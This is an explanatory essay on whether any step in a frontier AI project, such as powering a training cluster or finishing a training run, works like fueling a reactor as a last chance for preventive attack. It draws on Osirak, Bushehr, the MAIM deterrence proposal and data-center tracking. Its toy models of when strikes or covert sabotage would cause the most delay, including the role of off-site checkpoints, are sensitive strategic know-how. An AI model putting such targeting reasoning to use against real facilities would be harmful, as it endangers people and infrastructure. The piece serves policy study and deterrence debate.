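# Points of No Return in Frontier AI Projects: Is There an Equivalent of Fueling a Reactor?

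## What does fueling a reactor change, and what would an AI equivalent have to do?

A preventive attack aims to stop a threat before it is imminent. For a state considering one, a point of no return is a step in a rival's project after which an attack would no longer achieve its purpose without unacceptable consequences. The usual example is starting up a fueled reactor. Bombing the reactor after that can spread radioactive material over people nearby, so a state that wants to destroy it has a reason to strike earlier. The period just before the step is the last-chance moment, when the state must attack or give up the option.

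The same question now arises for frontier AI projects, the efforts of a few large developers to build the most capable AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that uses AI to bid for dominance. If they are right, a government that fears a rival's project will want to know how long it can safely wait, and therefore whether any step in AI development works like fueling a reactor.

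### Osirak and Bushehr

Fresh fuel rods are only slightly radioactive, and workers can handle them without special shielding, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Radioactive Waste*. The fuel becomes dangerous when the reactor runs, because fission splits uranium atoms into lighter ones such as cesium-137 and strontium-90. These give off most of the heat and penetrating radiation in used fuel and have half-lives of about 30 years. "Fueling" is therefore shorthand for two events, loading and start-up, and the second makes the reactor hazardous to bomb.

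Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) gave the Security Council two expected start dates, early July and early September. It said that the reactor would then be "hot", and that no Israeli government could contemplate bombing it because this would bring lethal fallout over Baghdad. The US State Department's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981) records that Israel's intelligence chief privately gave an American diplomat the same reason, with September or October as the start date. His confidential remark is better evidence than the public letter, though Israel wanted to persuade both audiences. All these dates fall within the range of July to November 1981 that Israeli military intelligence had estimated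 the previous autumn, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*.

The feared fallout would probably have been much smaller than Israel claimed. Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service estimated it in a paper printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). He took the worst case for the core, 2.4 kg of fission products, and assumed that a direct hit vaporized it, that half of the material rose into a cloud, and that half of the cloud fell evenly on Baghdad. The result was 600 grams spread over 78 million square meters, or about 8 millionths of a gram per square meter. Treating fission products as equal to radium, Donnelly estimated that a person would need many millions of hours there to receive a potentially lethal dose. The radium comparison, which he called a substantial simplification, is the weakest step because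 fresh fission products are far more radioactive than radium, gram for gram. But his other assumptions all exaggerate the contamination, and he judged lethal exposure in the city "most unlikely". The deadline therefore depended on the harm that Israeli leaders expected, or said they expected, rather than on a physical estimate of it.

Bushehr, the Russian-built power reactor on Iran's Gulf coast, is an example of the same reasoning with an exact date. In August 2010 Iran announced that loading would begin on 21 August. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, said that Israel had only days left to strike, according to Ynet's *Bolton*. He placed the threshold even before loading, when the rods were "very close to the reactor", which is too early if unused fuel is as harmless as the NRC describes. He told Krieger of *The Jerusalem Post* that the loading was "a huge threshold". Iran's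 foreign ministry claimed that international law forbids attacks on installations with real fuel in them. Israel did not strike before the date, but this does not show whether the deadline influenced anyone, since Bolton himself had doubted that a strike was coming.

The more recent record fits the idea of a fueling threshold. In June 2025 a strike hit Iran's unfinished heavy water reactor at Khondab, formerly called Arak. It held no nuclear material, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected no radiological consequence. Iran had told the agency that the reactor would start in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built nearby plant IAEA says* (2025). Bushehr, which was already operating, was not targeted. A projectile landed near it in March 2026 without damaging it, as Shafaq News' *IAEA warns of radioactive fallout risk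 from Iran’s Bushehr plant* (2026) reported. In July the head of the IAEA said that the agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). But Bushehr was also a less valuable target, as Doreen Horschig and Bailey Schiff point out in CSIS's *The Fallout Factor in Targeting Iran’s Nuclear Program*. In their account, fallout influences which sites Israel attacks but matters less than what each site contributes to a weapon. Fallout alone therefore cannot explain the restraint toward Bushehr.

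### Three meanings of "point of no return"

People use the phrase for three different events, and arguments about AI go wrong when they slide from one to another.

**The consequences of an attack become too serious.** The attacker could still destroy the target and set the project back, but doing so would now have worse consequences. Fueling a reactor is this kind of change, since a bomb can destroy a running reactor as easily as an idle one.

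**An attack no longer causes much delay** once the owner has hidden, hardened or copied the thing that matters. Iran's enrichment program is closer to this case than its reactors are. The plant at Fordow lies about 300 feet underground. After the US dropped 12 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on it, early satellite images suggested only partial damage, according to CSIS, which added that Iran had probably dispersed its highly enriched uranium to secret locations. For AI, the obvious counterpart is a copy of the trained model stored where the attacker cannot reach it.

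**The project has succeeded.** The owner has the weapon, or whatever else the attacker feared, and there is nothing left to prevent.

These events can be years apart. In a second paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Donnelly estimated that Osirak, in normal research use, would have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. If Iraq had run the reactor only to make plutonium, had escaped notice and had already solved every other problem of bomb design, it might have had one sophisticated device within two years. He thought that combination unlikely. Even on the fastest plutonium schedule, start-up would have closed Israel's option well before Iraq had a bomb. Fueling is a troublesome deadline because it forces a decision while the threat is still distant and the evidence about it is still poor.

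### The value of an attack

A small formula keeps the three meanings apart. The notation is this reference's own and does not come from the literature on preventive war. The value of attack is the harm that an attacker expects to avoid by attacking at a given date, minus the expected cost:

A = q × D × h − C

q is the probability that the project is the dangerous one, D is the delay the attack would cause, in months, and h is the harm avoided for each month of delay. C is the expected harm from attacking, including retaliation and harm to bystanders. h and C are in the same arbitrary units.

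In an invented example for a reactor, q = 0.6, D = 24 and h = 1, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 24 × 1 = 14.4. Before fueling, C is 5, so A is 9.4. After fueling, the prospect of fallout raises C to 20, lowering A to −5.6. The bombs would do the same damage, and Iraq or Iran would take just as long to rebuild, but a government reasoning this way would no longer attack.

The other two meanings involve a drop in D. If the owner hides a spare, for example, a strike might set the project back by six months instead of 24. If the project has already finished, a strike can't delay it at all.

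| Situation | q | D | h | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any such step | 0.6 | 24 | 1 | 5 | 9.4 |
| Attack has become too costly | 0.6 | 24 | 1 | 20 | −5.6 |
| Attack has stopped working | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | −1.4 |
| The project has succeeded | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −5.0 |

The bottom row is probably too favorable to the attacker, because an owner who has finished a weapon can retaliate with it, which also raises C.

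The formula is crude because it treats every month of delay as equally valuable and leaves out other actions the attacker could take, such as negotiating or building defenses. A positive A therefore means only that attacking looks better than doing nothing, not that an attack would be wise, lawful or right.

It does explain why governments wait and then hurry. A state that watches a project usually learns more about it over time. Early on, it might put q at 0.3, which makes A only 2.2 with the other numbers unchanged. Later, with better intelligence, it might put q at 0.6, which raises A to 9.4. As long as C and D hold steady, waiting does little harm and improves the decision. Once a point of no return is known, the state does best to wait until just before that step, because waiting any longer would forfeit everything it had gained by waiting.

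### Four tests for an AI candidate

Fueling works as a deadline because it has several properties at once, and taking them away one at a time shows what each contributes.

1. **It happens on a date.** Suppose that C rose from 5 to 20 evenly over 30 months. A would then fall by 0.5 a month and reach zero after almost 19 months. Waiting one more month would never cost more than 0.5, so no particular month would be the last chance. With fueling, the whole loss of 15 arrives at once.

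2. **Outsiders can see it coming.** A threshold that a rival discovers only afterwards cannot hurry the rival. Iran announced the date for Bushehr; for Osirak, Israel relied on intelligence and got a window of a few months. Even a reactor's condition can be unclear from outside. After the 1981 raid some US officials did not know whether the reactor had gone hot, and scrambled to find out whether it was leaking, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*.

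3. **The value of attack falls sharply across it.** A milestone can be public, expensive and technically impressive without changing A at all. The fall must also be large enough to matter to the decision. If the expected benefit in the reactor example were 40 instead of 14.4, fueling would cut A from 35 to 20, and a government could still rationally attack the next day.

4. **The fall cannot be undone.** If the cost of attacking came back down a few months later, a rival that missed its chance could wait for the next one. A reactor that has run does not become safe to bomb again when its operators switch it off. According to the NRC, a typical used fuel assembly still gives off more than 10,000 rem an hour at its surface ten years after it leaves the reactor, against a fatal dose of about 500. The operators could ship the used fuel away, but the attacker cannot count on that.

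Fueling a reactor passes these tests imperfectly. The date can be vague, outsiders can misread the reactor's condition, and the fall in A rests on a forecast of fallout that was probably wrong in the Osirak case. An AI equivalent would therefore only have to pass them about as well as fueling does, and it would have to do so because the step itself changes the benefits or drawbacks of an attack.

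### The stages of a frontier AI project

Building a frontier AI system begins with **chips**, specialized processors that perform enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controls on these chips to controls on enriched uranium, since chips and uranium are both physical, scarce and hard to do without. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, then needs a **site**, meaning one or more data centers with racks for the chips, fast links between them, and cooling equipment. Many chips working together on one model form a training cluster, which can occupy one site or several.

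The next step is **energization**, which means connecting a data center, or part of one, to working electric power. Large sites usually come online one hall or building at a time. Until this point the project consists of construction and purchasing, and the buildings contain no trained AI model. The comparison with a reactor is most tempting at this step because an expensive and visible facility goes from off to on.

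With power available, the developer can start **pretraining**, the first and broadest stage of training. A model at the start of pretraining is a very long list of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The computers show it text and other data, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an immense number of times. One continuous computation of this kind is a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The size of a run matters because it predicts much of a model's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between computation and scores on standard tests. However, even the developer does not know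 in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do.

During the run, the system regularly saves **checkpoints**, which are copies of the weights, usually stored with the data needed to resume training from that point. Engineers make them mainly so that they don't have to start over when hardware fails. A training run therefore leaves behind a series of partly trained models, each of them a set of files.

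**Post-training** follows, in which the developer trains the pretrained model further to add skills and shape its behavior. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training can turn a model that only continues text into one that writes working software or carries out a long research task, so a rival that judges a project by its pretraining alone may misjudge what the project will produce. **Testing** overlaps with post-training. The developer measures the model's abilities, looks for dangerous ones such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and checks whether the model follows instructions.

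**Deployment** is the use of the finished model. The developer loads copies of the weights onto computers, often in many places, and lets people or other programs send the model tasks. A company can deploy a model internally, including to help design the next one, well before customers hear of it.

In practice, the stages are less orderly than the sequence above suggests. A reactor starts up for the first time only once, while an AI developer repeats these stages and often runs several at the same time, for example post-training one model while pretraining another and building the site for a third. A rival looking for its last chance to act would first have to decide which model, and which run, it was worried about. That uncertainty is part of q in the formula.

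### Why a state might attack one

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument for attack rests on two possible outcomes. If a rival builds such a system and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, for instance by finding its opponents' missile submarines and mobile launchers so that they can't retaliate. Because either outcome threatens the other states' survival, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that those states will not simply wait.

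Rapid progress would add to the worry because rivals would have little time to respond. In their example, AI systems that could do AI research without human help might compress a decade of progress into a year. They also note that governments have considered preventive attacks before, citing American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect rivals to disable its project, so it has reason not to try. They claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, which critics dispute. The threats form a ladder:

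- **Espionage:** intelligence services learn what a rival is building and how far it has come.
- **Covert sabotage:** the attacker quietly degrades the project while hiding its own part in the damage.
- **Overt cyberattack:** the attacker disrupts the project openly, without physical force.
- **Kinetic attack:** the attacker strikes data centers or the power plants that supply them. The three authors think this is probably unnecessary.
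- **Broader hostilities:** the conflict spreads to large numbers of data centers or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Under this proposal, if leaders believe that national survival is at stake, h is very large, and raising C by as much as in the reactor example would not hold them back. With h at 10 instead of 1, the expected benefit is 144, and raising C from 5 to 20 still leaves A at 124. For A to turn negative, C would have to be enormous, as it might be if the target state has nuclear weapons and would use them, or else D or q would have to be tiny. This makes an exact AI equivalent of fueling less likely. A data center also contains nothing like fission products, so switching on the machines does not create a new substance that a blast would scatter over a city. Bombing it could still kill people on or near the site and cut off services that others depend on, which is why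 Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote locations.

A also has a different value on each rung of the ladder, because sabotage and bombing differ in both cost and effect. Suppose covert sabotage costs 1 and delays a project by three months. With q = 0.6 and h = 1, it is worth 0.8, far less than the 9.4 of a successful strike before the cost jumps. If some step then makes a strike prohibitively expensive, sabotage is still worth 0.8. A step could end the opportunity for missile strikes but not for hacking, or the reverse, so a claim that an AI project has passed its point of no return is incomplete without the kind of attack it applies to.

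MAIM is less exact about when to strike than Israel was about Osirak. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state must expect rivals to disable its project "before it nears completion". They doubt that building underground would protect the project, because they estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it throughout construction. A large site above ground is easy to find by satellite. But completion could mean the day the cluster has power, the end of pretraining, or the day the developer has a tested model and several copies of it. A government that picked the wrong one would strike either a half-built project of uncertain purpose or one that had already produced what the government feared.

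## Does switching on a large training cluster close a window for attack?

The largest AI sites open in stages, and a state planning to attack one would usually destroy more by waiting until the machines were running. Still, powering up a training cluster looks more like starting a reactor than any other moment that could count as completion, and outside observers can often tell roughly when it happens.

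### How a site comes into service

Data center builders follow a fairly regular order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls. Then they install cooling equipment and a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid, and finally they test the systems (commissioning). Some build a power plant on the site because getting a grid connection takes a long time. They install the racks of AI chips late in this sequence.

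At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the power came before the chips. The infrastructure company Crusoe is building the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Construction began in June 2024, and the first two buildings had power within a year, according to Crusoe (2025). Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, from the research organization Epoch AI, puts the first building in full operation around 26 September and the second around 24 December. So the two buildings held few or no AI chips when the power came on, and the first needed at least three more months to reach full operation. A state watching for the day the cluster "goes on" would have to choose between the day the power arrived and the day the chips were working.

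Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, grew in larger jumps. SpaceXAI, which older reports call xAI, owns the chips. The table shows each site's growth in IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling. The figures come from Epoch AI's Abilene page and its *Colossus 2*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Site | In service by | Added (MW) | Total (MW) | Added, as share of planned total |
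|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | September 2025 | 103 | 103 | 12.5% |
| | December 2025 | 103 | 206 | 12.5% |
| | May 2026 | 206 | 412 | 25% |
| | September 2026 | 206 | 618 | 25% |
| | November 2026 (estimate) | 206 | 824 | 25% |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | 239 | 239 | 16% |
| | April 2026 | 251 | 490 | 16% |
| | June 2026 | 456 | 946 | 30% |
| | Early 2027 (projection) | 585 | 1,531 | 38% |

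The June 2026 figure for Colossus 2 covers all capacity added in the ten weeks since the previous estimate, so the 456 MW may have come into service in several smaller parts. These two sites are among the three largest that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

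### What outsiders can see, and how early

Outsiders get long warning of a large training cluster. The median time from clearing land to 1 GW of capacity has been 2 to 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared ground and new buildings. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, analysts buy sharper images and look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

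Cooling equipment is especially informative because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer the power of the computers inside. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, estimated at 946 MW, that margin would give a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, although the company's own filings support the estimate.

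Permit applications, state filings and utility announcements can give even earlier notice. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360 MW power plant at Abilene five months before the public announcement of Stargate, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. For another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, state filings list completion dates for individual buildings as far ahead as May 2028. Epoch AI adds six months to each date for installation and commissioning. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at the first Colossus site and would probably get another 150 MW that fall.

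Company announcements are less reliable. Khazna, which is building a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation found unfinished foundations in a satellite image from earlier that month. Khazna had promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April statement it moved the first phase to December 2026.

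Even careful observers of an American site misjudge when it is switched on. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four Abilene buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was in operation, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the date for the third and fourth to 23 May, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. In June, Cleanview cited a Crusoe press release in reporting that they were still not online. These accounts differ by at least six weeks, even though anyone could follow the construction through satellite images and public filings. That range is still no wider than Israel's estimate for Osirak, which spanned several months, so energization is about as visible as fueling a reactor.

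China's data centers are harder to watch with public tools. Their substations are often inside buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The Chinese sites it follows can be much smaller than the American ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center from 184 to 170 MW and put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. A government has spies and better satellites, but it would also have to find out how many such sites were working on the same project.

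Nobody can see from outside what the computers are doing. Ordinary satellite images do not show chips or racks, and once construction ends there is little left to observe except vehicles. Thermal images might show that a building is giving off heat, but a cluster does that whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use, and that one site can run many jobs for different customers. According to Crusoe, both training and inference (running finished models) had begun at Abilene by the end of September 2025.

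The company using a cluster can also change after construction starts. OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene and then withdrew, and Microsoft made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW. Anthropic began using Colossus 2 in June 2026, sixteen months after land clearing began there. A state that had attacked either site early to stop one developer might have hit capacity that later went to another. In the formula for the value of attack, this lowers q, the probability that the target is the dangerous project.

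### What a strike would destroy before and after

Switching on a training cluster adds no hazard comparable to the fallout from striking a fueled reactor. A strike could set fire to batteries or fuel, but at Colossus 2 the batteries and gas turbines were in place before the first cluster came online, so the fire risk was already there. A strike during construction may endanger more people than one during operation. Thousands of workers were building at Abilene around the clock, according to Cleanview, while a finished data center needs far fewer.

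The computing equipment is also worth more than twice as much as the building around it. Epoch AI's cost model assigns $38 billion to each gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, construction and utilities. Epoch AI values a 103 MW building at Abilene at $3.9 billion, which in those proportions is about $1.2 billion for the facility and $2.7 billion for the computing equipment. An attack before the racks arrive would destroy the $1.2 billion facility, and the owner could send the chips somewhere else. The same attack three or four months later would destroy nearly all of the $3.9 billion.

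Price is an imperfect guide to how long the owner would need to recover. According to Cleanview, the wait has reached seven years both for combined-cycle gas turbines, the kind most power plants use, and for a grid connection in Northern Virginia. Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines to avoid the delay. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national AI capacity as depending on several inputs with different lead times, including chips, electricity and water, and notes that a country with plenty of chips can still lack the power to run them. The model contains no numerical simulation, so it can't be used to determine which shortage would matter most. If power is the scarce input, an early strike might set the owner back longer than the $1.2 billion suggests.

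But this does not give the attacker a reason to hurry. The power equipment is still there after the chips arrive, so a later strike of the same size can destroy both. Until the site has produced something that would survive its loss, the expected delay D stays the same or rises as the racks are installed. The best time to strike a data center may therefore be just after start-up, whereas the best time to strike a reactor is before it.

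### Eight buildings, two months apart

A hypothetical 960 MW site shows how much the gradual opening matters. It has eight buildings of 120 MW each. The first opens at month 0 and another opens every two months until month 14, each adding one eighth of the capacity.

Suppose first that opening the whole site raises the cost of attacking it, C, from 5 to 20, as fueling did in the reactor example. Each building that opens adds 1.875 to C. With q = 0.6, D = 24 and h = 1, the value of attack starts at 9.4 and falls as each building opens. Now suppose instead that C stays at 5 and the chips increase the delay. An attack on the empty site delays the owner by 8 months, and each working building adds 2 months, up to 24.

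| Buildings in service | Month | MW | A if only the cost rises | A if only the delay rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | before 0 | 0 | 9.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 480 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 600 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 720 | −1.9 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 960 | −5.6 | 9.4 |

If only the cost rises, attacking stops being worthwhile when the sixth building opens at month 10. A government that missed that date would lose very little, because A has already fallen almost to zero by then and the expiring option is worth only 0.025. In the reactor example, by contrast, an option worth 9.4 expires when the reactor starts. If only the delay rises, each opening makes an attack more worthwhile, and the first one turns A positive.

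When both happen at these rates, A starts at −0.2 and falls to −5.6, so there was never a window to close. If the cost rises by only half as much, A climbs to 1.9. Whether the window closes therefore depends on the cost of attacking a working site, which switching on the power does not determine.

Real sites grow less evenly than this one. The largest steps at Abilene were a quarter of the total, and the last planned step at Colossus 2 is 38 percent. A step that size could matter to a government that was already close to a decision. It could also matter if a training run needed some minimum number of chips, because the building that reached the minimum would matter more than the others. However, a developer can often start with fewer chips and accept a longer run. If the work divided perfectly, a run that takes 90 days on all eight buildings would take 120 days on six. Six are available at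 month 10, so the developer could finish the run at about month 14, just as the eighth building opened. A rival that had treated the site's completion as its last chance to attack would be too late, because the model would already exist.

### What changes once a site is working

It is still reasonable to treat entry into service as a threshold, because a working data center, unlike an empty building, may serve many people, including the armed forces. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that adversaries may want to sabotage AI systems that support military, industrial or critical infrastructure projects. C rises because bombing the computers that run such systems would do harm well beyond the site, and because the owner's government would be more likely to treat it as an attack on the country than as damage to a company's property.

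The recent war in the Gulf showed that a government will attack working data centers. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks caused regional outages. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes them as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. These sites had civilian customers, which did not protect them. But Iran was already at war and may have wanted the outages, while a state making a preventive attack on one AI project would normally want to limit the damage to everyone else. The strikes therefore don't show how much civilian harm would matter to a government trying to avoid a wider war.

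Military work at the site gives the owner's government more reason to retaliate, but, as Balents argues, it also weakens any claim that the site is neutral commercial property. A rival might find attacking such a site more dangerous but easier to justify.

The owner also has partial control over the rise in C. A developer could deliberately run hospital or banking services on the same machines as its most sensitive training run, so that rivals hesitate to attack them. It could also lower C again by moving those services elsewhere. The operator of a reactor that has run has no similar control over C. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that developers will keep everyday services separate and be open enough about AI projects that states can avoid hitting those services.

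A cluster that has been switched on can also go off again for ordinary reasons. During its first winter, Stargate Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview. An idle data center is no more hazardous to bomb than one that has never run. A rival that missed the opening of one building would also have later buildings, and eventually bigger sites, to target. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and has passed between several companies, according to Epoch AI, so a site that looks decisive when it opens may not a year later.

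A working site's output is harder to reverse. The chips can train models and run experiments, and the results can outlast the building if someone has copied them elsewhere. On the first day there are no results to protect. At the invented site, the fifth building opens in month 8, and by then the first four have together done as much computing as the full site would do in two and a half months. Whether that is enough to matter depends on what the developer ran, which a rival can't tell from the number of buildings with power.

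This is also why switching on a cluster makes a poor red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a red line for deterrence should be possible to monitor, clearly communicated, and related to the act the deterring state wants to prevent. A government could announce a limit of, say, 500 MW at one site and check it reasonably well from satellite images. But the limit would also apply to a large chatbot service, and would miss a dangerous project spread over several smaller sites. The paper's example of a red line is training a model that reaches an advanced level of cyber ability, which a developer could do in a data center that had been running for years.

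## Does the start or the finish of a decisive training run matter more?

The finish of a training run matters more than the start, because it gives the developer a new model. A developer can start a run on any day when enough chips are free, and nothing looks different that day from outside the building. Starting a run also changes very little for an attacker. But the value of an attack does not drop suddenly on the last day of a run, and developers keep improving a model long after its largest run has ended.

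### How long a run takes

The size of a run follows from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data, for other chips, or for failed parts to return to service.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent utilization, performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 as of September 2025, would take this cluster 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

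The largest runs have probably grown since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source. The chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. If each can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and utilization was again 40 percent, the run used between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. This is up to twice the Grok 4 estimate, but the duration and utilization are both guesses, so the true figure could easily be half as large.

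More chips can also make a run of a given size much shorter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs. At the speed and utilization assumed for Astra, that many chips would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. A developer with such a cluster may prefer to train something bigger, but a rival can't count on having months to react. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that deterrence by sabotage requires states to detect and respond to a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time the project needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. A response that takes a month to prepare would be quick enough for the 145-day run but not for the two-week one.

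### An attack on day 100

Suppose a rival destroys the cluster on day 100 of the 145-day run, when about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 69 percent of the work, is complete. The owner has only one other cluster, half as large.

If a checkpoint from day 100 survives somewhere else, the owner can resume from it. The smaller cluster runs at half speed, so the remaining 45 days of work take 90 days. The model is ready on day 190 instead of day 145, a delay of 45 days. If no checkpoint survives, the owner has to repeat the whole run, which takes 290 days on the smaller cluster. The model is then ready on day 390, a delay of 245 days.

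The same calculation works for other dates. Let T be the length of the run on the original cluster, t the day of the attack, and c the day on which the owner saved the newest surviving checkpoint. Let s be the speed of the remaining cluster compared with the destroyed one. Then:

delay = t + (T − c)/s − T

With s = 0.5, each day of progress saved elsewhere spares the owner two days of repeated work. If the newest surviving copy is a week old, the delay is 14 days longer than it would be with an up-to-date copy.

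| Day of attack | Share of run completed | Delay if the latest checkpoint survives | Delay if none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0% | 145 days | 145 days |
| 50 | 34% | 95 days | 195 days |
| 100 | 69% | 45 days | 245 days |
| 140 | 97% | 5 days | 285 days |
| 145 (finish) | 100% | 0 days | 290 days |

On the first day of a training run, a rival can cause the same delay whether or not the owner keeps copies of the checkpoints elsewhere. Each day after that, the delay shrinks by a day if copies exist elsewhere and grows by a day if all the checkpoints are at the site. A rival that expects the owner to have copies elsewhere therefore has its best chance before the run begins, while one that expects no copies gains by waiting.

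Copying the weights off the site is what reduces the delay from an attack, and the developer can do this at any time during the run or after it. Finishing the run does not cause a sudden drop. If the copies are safe, the delay has already shrunk to five days by day 140. If everything is at the site, an attack on the day after the finish still causes a 290-day delay, and this remains true until someone copies the finished weights elsewhere.

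Whether a fresh checkpoint survives can change the sign of A, the value of attack. Suppose q is 0.6 and C is 5, as in the reactor example, but each month of delay is worth 2 instead of 1. If a fresh checkpoint survives, the attack causes a month and a half of delay and A is −3.2. If none survives, it causes about eight months of delay and A is 4.8. A rival would have to know the owner's backup arrangements to tell which case it was in.

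These numbers depend on the second cluster being free at once and needing little adjustment to take over the work, but it would usually be busy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving customers. An owner in that position could stop some experiments to rescue an interrupted run, though this would delay the next model. It would also keep what it had learned from earlier experiments, so even a complete restart would not put the project back at the beginning.

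Checkpoints protect the owner less well against the covert operations that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which degrade a run without destroying anything. If the damage begins on day 60 and engineers notice it on day 100, the checkpoints saved in between may contain it too. The owner would have to go back to day 60 and lose 40 days of training, even with the cluster intact. An attacker can interfere this way only while a computation is in progress, so the run is a real window of opportunity.

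### Why the start commits so little

A rival that strikes the day after a training run starts destroys little more than it would have destroyed the day before. Infobae's estimate of Astra's cost uses $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. At those prices, a day of training on 100,000 GPUs costs $6 million to $8.4 million, while one fully equipped building at Abilene is worth about $3.9 billion.

Stopping and restarting a training run is also ordinary for its owner. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google simulated large training clusters, assuming each chip is interrupted once a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips is interrupted about every five minutes, so developers have to build systems that routinely recover from failures.

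They can also stop a run on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system for monitoring reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Pauses delay research, and OpenAI said that its new security measures had done so at great cost. But a developer can still give up a run it has begun, for example after a warning from another government, so a rival has no reason to think that its last chance to negotiate ends when the run starts.

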